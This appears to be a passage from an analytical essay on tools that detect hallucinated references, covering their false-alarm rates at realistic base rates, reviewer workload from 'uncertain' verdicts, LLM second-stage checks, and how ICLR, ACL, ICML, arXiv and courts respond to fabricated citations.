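| bibtex-updater | 7.5% | 24.8% | 46.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 16.3% | 33.4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 71% |

In the test, 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, but when hallucinations make up 2% of cases, it raises 24 false alarms for every hallucination it catches.

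The the checkers rank in the same order in every column because the odds that a flagged reference is hallucinated are π / (1 − π) × d / f, and only d / f differs between checkers. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses half the hallucinations, but its flags are more reliable than Opus 4.7's because it wrongly flags a third as many real references. A low false positive rate isn't enough by itself. A program that only tests whether a DOI exists has the lowest rate, 4.3%, but it catches so few hallucinations that its precision at a 2% base rate is 9.4%. For half of all flags to be right at that base rate, d has to be 49 times f, which a checker could achieve by catching 98% of hallucinations and flagging 2% of real references.

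Kim and colleagues treat a 2% base rate as realistic for a conference but admit the evidence is loose. Many audits count affected papers, not references, so a single fabrication among 50 references makes the whole paper count as affected. Most estimates for references are well below 2%. Zhao and colleagues' figure for arXiv was 0.39%. At that rate, about one in 17 of bibtex-updater's flags would be right. On the real submissions Kim and colleagues checked, the base rate was "indistinguishable from zero".

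Confirmed cases at ICLR also suggest that hallucinated references are rare. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated references from submissions that the conference had rejected, and ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If the valid submissions averaged 50 references each, the confirmed rate was about 0.08%. This is a minimum, because nobody knows how many fabrications the screening missed.

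### Ten thousand references

Suppose that bibtex-updater checks 10,000 references, of which 200 are hallucinated. Its published rates give roughly these results:

| Verdict | References | Hallucinated among them | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 664 | 164 | 25% |
| UNCERTAIN | 905 | 33 | 4% |
| Real | 8,431 | 3 | under 0.1% |

The uncertain group has a third more references than the flagged group but a fifth as many hallucinations. A reviewer would have to look up four flagged references or about 27 uncertain ones to find one hallucination.

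These numbers are approximate because they come from rounded figures. The uncertain row is the difference between two scorings from the previous section, one that counts abstentions as flags and one that counts them as real. Using the table of counts in that section would instead give about 970 uncertain verdicts and 35 hallucinations. Both versions assume that the real references resemble those in HALLMARK, which are each listed in at least two databases. Ordinary reference lists include some that are harder to verify, so the number of uncertain verdicts would probably be larger.

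Whether the unsettled references are worth reviewing depends on how many reviews a journal would do to prevent one miss. If nobody reviews the 905 references, 33 hallucinated ones get through. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, reviewing them all is worthwhile only if preventing a miss justifies more than about 27 reviews. A journal that would do only ten should accept all the references, as a two-way checker does when it calls unsettled references real. A journal that would do 50 should review them all. At arXiv's estimated base rate, only six or seven of about 890 unsettled references would be hallucinated, and hardly anyone could justify reviewing them.

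Kim and colleagues give mixed advice. For large conferences, they recommend running bibtex-updater and having people review the high-confidence flags, which leaves the uncertain references unread. Elsewhere, they recommend an uncertain verdict or a human reviewer for works missing from a single database. They estimate that NeurIPS has about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. Checking these would take bibtex-updater about 42 hours with eight copies running in parallel and, at the rates above, would produce some 45,000 uncertain verdicts. Resolving those by hand at five minutes each would take about 3,800 hours.

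An editor also can't use an uncertain verdict to pick out suspicious papers. If the checker's errors were independent, a paper with 50 references, all real, would have a 93% chance of at least one false flag and a 99% chance of at least one uncertain verdict. In practice the errors probably cluster in papers that cite poorly indexed work, so more papers would avoid them, but the verdicts would then fall mostly on authors in poorly indexed fields.

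That effect can be large in biomedicine. Kim and colleagues tuned bibtex-updater on machine learning papers, then tested it on 152 real biomedical references with cleaned-up records. The tool expects full author names, a single publication year and exact venue names, and it abstained on 71% of the references. At that rate, it would mark nearly 7,000 real works as uncertain in a batch of 10,000 references with 200 hallucinations.

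Kim and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the program loses coverage but not precision outside its own field. Its false positive rate in the test was 11.2%, but that figure counts abstentions on real references as correct. The program judged only about 44 of the 152 references and wrongly flagged about 17 of those.

### A second check by software

A person doesn't need to review every uncertain reference. A slower, more capable program can check them first and pass on only those it can't resolve.

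Kim and colleagues also ran their two-stage cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of GPT-5.1. Bibtex-updater forwarded 237 of the 1,119 references to Sonnet, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet called 151 hallucinated and two real, and left 84 unresolved. When unresolved references were counted as flagged, the cascade had a detection rate of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037. On the benchmark's second public test set, the detection rate was the same and the false positive rate was 0.058. If 2% of references were hallucinated, precision would be about 35% with the first pair of rates and 26% with the second.

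The first stage forwards some references that bibtex-updater alone would flag, so the cascade's false positive rate can be lower than the program's usual 0.051. Kim and colleagues designed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and treat all the cascade's results as an upper bound.

A more serious problem with applying this result to the workload example is that nearly all the forwarded references were hallucinated, so Sonnet, like GPT-5.1, could do well by almost never calling one real. The hypothetical pile of 905 contains about 872 real references and 33 hallucinated ones, so the second stage would have to be good at recognising real works, and two "real" verdicts out of 237 are no evidence that it is.

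The biomedical test is more useful because far more of its uncertain references were real. Sonnet gave a verdict on every real reference that bibtex-updater had left undecided. The combined false positive rate rose from 11.2% to 18.9%, so Sonnet wrongly flagged about 12 of the roughly 108 uncertain real references and cleared about 96. The detection rate rose from 77.7% to 97.5%.

For 10,000 biomedical references with 200 hallucinations, those rates imply this workload:

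| | bibtex-updater alone | With Sonnet 4.6 as second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | about 1,250 | about 2,050 |
| Uncertain verdicts on real references | about 7,000 | none |
| Hallucinations flagged | about 155 | about 195 |

The second stage cuts the number of references people have to review by about three-quarters and catches more hallucinations, although nine out of ten of the remaining flags are wrong. It is also cheap. A similar arrangement, in which Sonnet decided when to call bibtex-updater, cost an estimated $13 per thousand references at list prices from May 2026.

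But every real reference in that test had a DOI with a CrossRef record. Bibtex-updater returned an uncertain verdict because the details looked different, and a language model can often recognize the match despite the differences. A paper from a small regional conference that no database lists is harder, because searching the same databases again will find nothing. Sonnet would then have to guess or leave the reference unresolved, and the cascade counts unresolved references as flags.

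An author who has read an obscure paper can often settle such a case in a few minutes by sending a copy or a photograph of the title page, while a reviewer might search for an hour. At the rates in the first example, an author with 50 references would have to answer four or five such queries. That is a reasonable request before a paper is submitted, but much less reasonable if the paper will be rejected when its author doesn't reply.

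### Conferences act on confirmed cases

The large conferences have no middle outcome for references. ICLR's programme chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference. They describe no lesser response to a reference that was still doubtful after human checks, so in effect it counted as real.

Much of this caution comes from the consequences for authors. Li and colleagues' 807 fabricated references came from 647 rejected ICLR submissions, so at least 487 of those submissions had only one. For most of the submissions, then, a single reference may have decided whether the paper was considered at all. Neither an uncertain verdict nor an unchecked flag is nearly enough evidence for refusing to consider a paper.

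ICLR ran two detectors on all its reviews and told area chairs when both flagged a review as entirely machine-generated. The area chairs treated this as one sign of quality among others. Doubtful evidence was useful because an area chair can give a review less weight without punishing anyone. A conference that can only accept or reject a paper has no comparable way to act on a doubtful reference.

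ACL also acted only on confirmed cases. It checked the final versions of accepted papers, by which time some authors might already have made travel plans. The organisers later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. This is a lighter penalty than a ban, but the authors still lose their place at the conference.

Under ICML's definition, a reference counts as hallucinated if an area chair fails to find a similar title, so some doubtful cases are decided against the author. These could include a reference to a real paper that exists only in print. ICML's general rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, forbid fabricated data and require proper citation, but they don't cover hallucinated references or inconclusive searches. Li and colleagues report that ICML and the computer security conference ACM CCS announced policies similar to ICLR's for 2026.

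### arXiv holds papers back

A hallucinated reference can have longer-lasting consequences on arXiv, where many researchers post papers before peer review. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Hallucinated references meet this threshold, as do chatbot remarks left in the text, such as a note telling the author to replace placeholder data with actual results.

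Accounts of what follows the suspension differ slightly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in posts quoted by 404 Media that later submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Sigurðsson says this condition applies in a number of cases and is typically lifted after three such papers.

No flag from the checkers above comes close to incontrovertible evidence. At a base rate of 2%, raising the probability of hallucination to 99% requires multiplying the odds by about 4,850. A flag from bibtex-updater multiplies them by 16, and an uncertain verdict by less than two, so a person has to supply nearly all the evidence. daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report describes a procedure in which moderators flag a violation, section chairs confirm it before any penalty, and authors can appeal.

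Unlike the conferences, arXiv has something like an uncertain verdict, though it applies to whole submissions. When a quality-assurance tool flags a submission or a moderator has doubts about it, arXiv holds it for review. CERN Courier reports that the number of held submissions has risen even faster than the rejection rate, and Sigurðsson says they put "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators. Many of these papers have problems other than their references, so the increase doesn't measure how well citation checkers work, but it does show that a middle category can overload the people who review the papers in it.

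### Courts and missing page numbers

Courts face the same problem with invented cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, from both lawyers and people representing themselves. They also built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with five kinds of inserted error.

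GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors. It found every nonexistent case and 97.1% of citations that led to a different case from the one named. But it caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out official page numbers. The same gap produces CiteTracer's code P3.

An uncertain verdict would be useful here to a law clerk with a subscription to a commercial database such as Westlaw, who can look up the page and so has evidence that the program lacks. It would be little help to a litigant without a lawyer, who usually can't look up the page. Liu and colleagues therefore ask courts to provide free access to official versions of opinions, which would let programs settle many of these cases without human review.

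They don't report a false positive rate, so nobody can calculate from their results how many of GPT-5's warnings would be wrong in ordinary filings. Hallucinated citations could be much more common in filings drafted by a chatbot than in research papers. In their test of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts, GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. In a document with that rate, about 53% of the flags from a checker with bibtex-updater's error rates would be correct. Knowing how an author produced a reference list can therefore matter as much as a better checker.

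Honest mistakes will also trigger some warnings. GPT-5 found more than ten citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021. In one brief, the lawyer had cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. A volume number with one wrong digit can lead to an unrelated case, just as an invented citation can.

Liu and colleagues propose automatic screening when a document is filed, or before. Clerks could then help people correct their filings, and a doubtful citation would lead to a question. That makes a large number of uncertain cases easier to tolerate, because a mistaken query takes some of the litigant's time but doesn't make them lose the case.

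### How people read the label

All these calculations assume that people look up every uncertain reference and don't treat the verdict itself as evidence of misconduct. Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Badalova and Mayr tested programs but not how people respond to their verdicts. Badalova and Mayr advise users to check references labelled "not found" or "mismatch" by hand, but a busy editor who sees forty such labels in a day may not check them all.

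The word "uncertain" could lead editors to overestimate or underestimate the risk. In the example of 10,000 references, only 4% of the uncertain pile was hallucinated, so an editor who takes the word to mean an even chance would overestimate the risk about 13-fold. An editor who looks up 26 uncertain references and finds that all of them are real may reasonably stop looking, and then miss that the 27th is hallucinated.

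To measure these reactions, researchers could give editors the same references with one of three labels: "uncertain", "not found in three databases" or "about 4% likely to be hallucinated". They could then record how many references the editors look up, how many authors they contact and how many papers they reject. A journal with its own uncertain pile could start more simply by checking a random hundred of those references by hand. In the example, that would turn up about four hallucinations, which would help the journal judge roughly whether the other 805 are worth checking.
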